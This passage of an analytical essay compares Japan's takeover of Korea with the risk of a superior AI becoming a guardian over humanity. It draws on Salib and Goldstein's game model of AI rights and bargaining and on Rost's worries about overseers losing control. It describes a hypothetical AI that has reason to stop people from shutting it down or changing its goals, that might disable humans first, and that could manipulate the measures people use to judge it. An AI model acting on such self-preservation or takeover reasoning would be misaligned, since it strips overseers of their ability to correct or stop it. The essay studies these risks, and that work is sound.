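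Rost argues that timing matters because if an AI became far more capable than the people overseeing it, they might lose the practical ability to overrule it while keeping the legal right. Legislatures, by contrast, can safely delegate power to a central bank because they can judge its performance and change its mandate.

The Korean chronology fits this view, since the Seoul garrison fought only after Japan had taken control of the government. But early refusal also needs enough power to back it up. Gojong refused the protectorate treaty in 1905 but could not stop Japan.

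Some experts fear that giving AI systems legal rights would outlaw an off-switch. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights conflict all the time and that the law has ways of balancing them. An AI could therefore have rights without an absolute right to keep running.

### Rights and bargaining

Salib and Goldstein think that giving AI systems rights would make conflict less likely. In their model, humans and a capable AI with different goals are in a prisoner's dilemma. People have reason to switch the AI off or change its goals, and it has reason to stop them. Each side does best by disabling the other first, though a fight would badly hurt both. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that both sides can profit from many small trades.

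They illustrate this with a simple game. A side that permanently disables the other gets 10 points, but if both sides try, each gets 2. Each round of honest trade gives both sides 4. Three rounds earn each side 12, more than the 10 from attacking, but two rounds earn only 8, so peace depends on both sides expecting the trade to last. They must also trust each other, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant these rights before AI systems are dangerous, as a costly signal that humans intend to cooperate.

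This proposal is mainly for avoiding a guardian, and it would be much less help to people already living under one. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing, and that had nothing to gain from trade, would have no reason to cooperate.

Bargaining could also prevent a fight and still leave people with very little. In another of the paper's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both gain from a deal that shares out the 20% the war would have destroyed. If the AI would instead win 99 times in 100 and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, the AI could expect about 98% from fighting, so it would have no reason to offer people more than about 2%.

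Salib and Goldstein would answer that trade creates wealth. The more capable an AI is, the more it loses by spending time on less valuable tasks, so it could still gain by paying people to do them. This argument would fail if the AI were mainly short of something people need to survive, such as energy.

They are also sceptical of bare promises, because humans could not credibly commit to never shutting an AI down arbitrarily as AI became more capable. Under an AI guardian, people would be relying on the AI's promise instead. Japan's promise in 1905 to protect the dignity of the Korean imperial house did not keep Gojong on the throne.

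### How much can Korea prove?

A single colonial war proves very little about AI. Japan needed Korean auxiliaries, Korean money and foreign consent, and a far more capable system might need none of these. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step in an argument about AI catastrophe needs its own evidence, because support for one step does not carry over to the others. The gendarmerie's survival after the uprising, for example, is a reason to worry about emergency powers but not evidence that an AI would see protesters as a threat.

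A deeper difference, according to Rost, is that people under a guardian might be unable to follow its reasoning at all. Theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, so people can follow their rulers' reasons and judge the results. Koreans could understand what the gendarmes were doing, and historians can compare Itō's public statements with his telegrams. A guardian could also influence the measures people used to judge it. They might never learn whether it had tightened control because of their resistance or had planned to all along.

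The comparison is closer for human governments that use AI to police their own people. Like Japan in 1907, they still have budgets, foreign neighbours and officials who disagree with one another.
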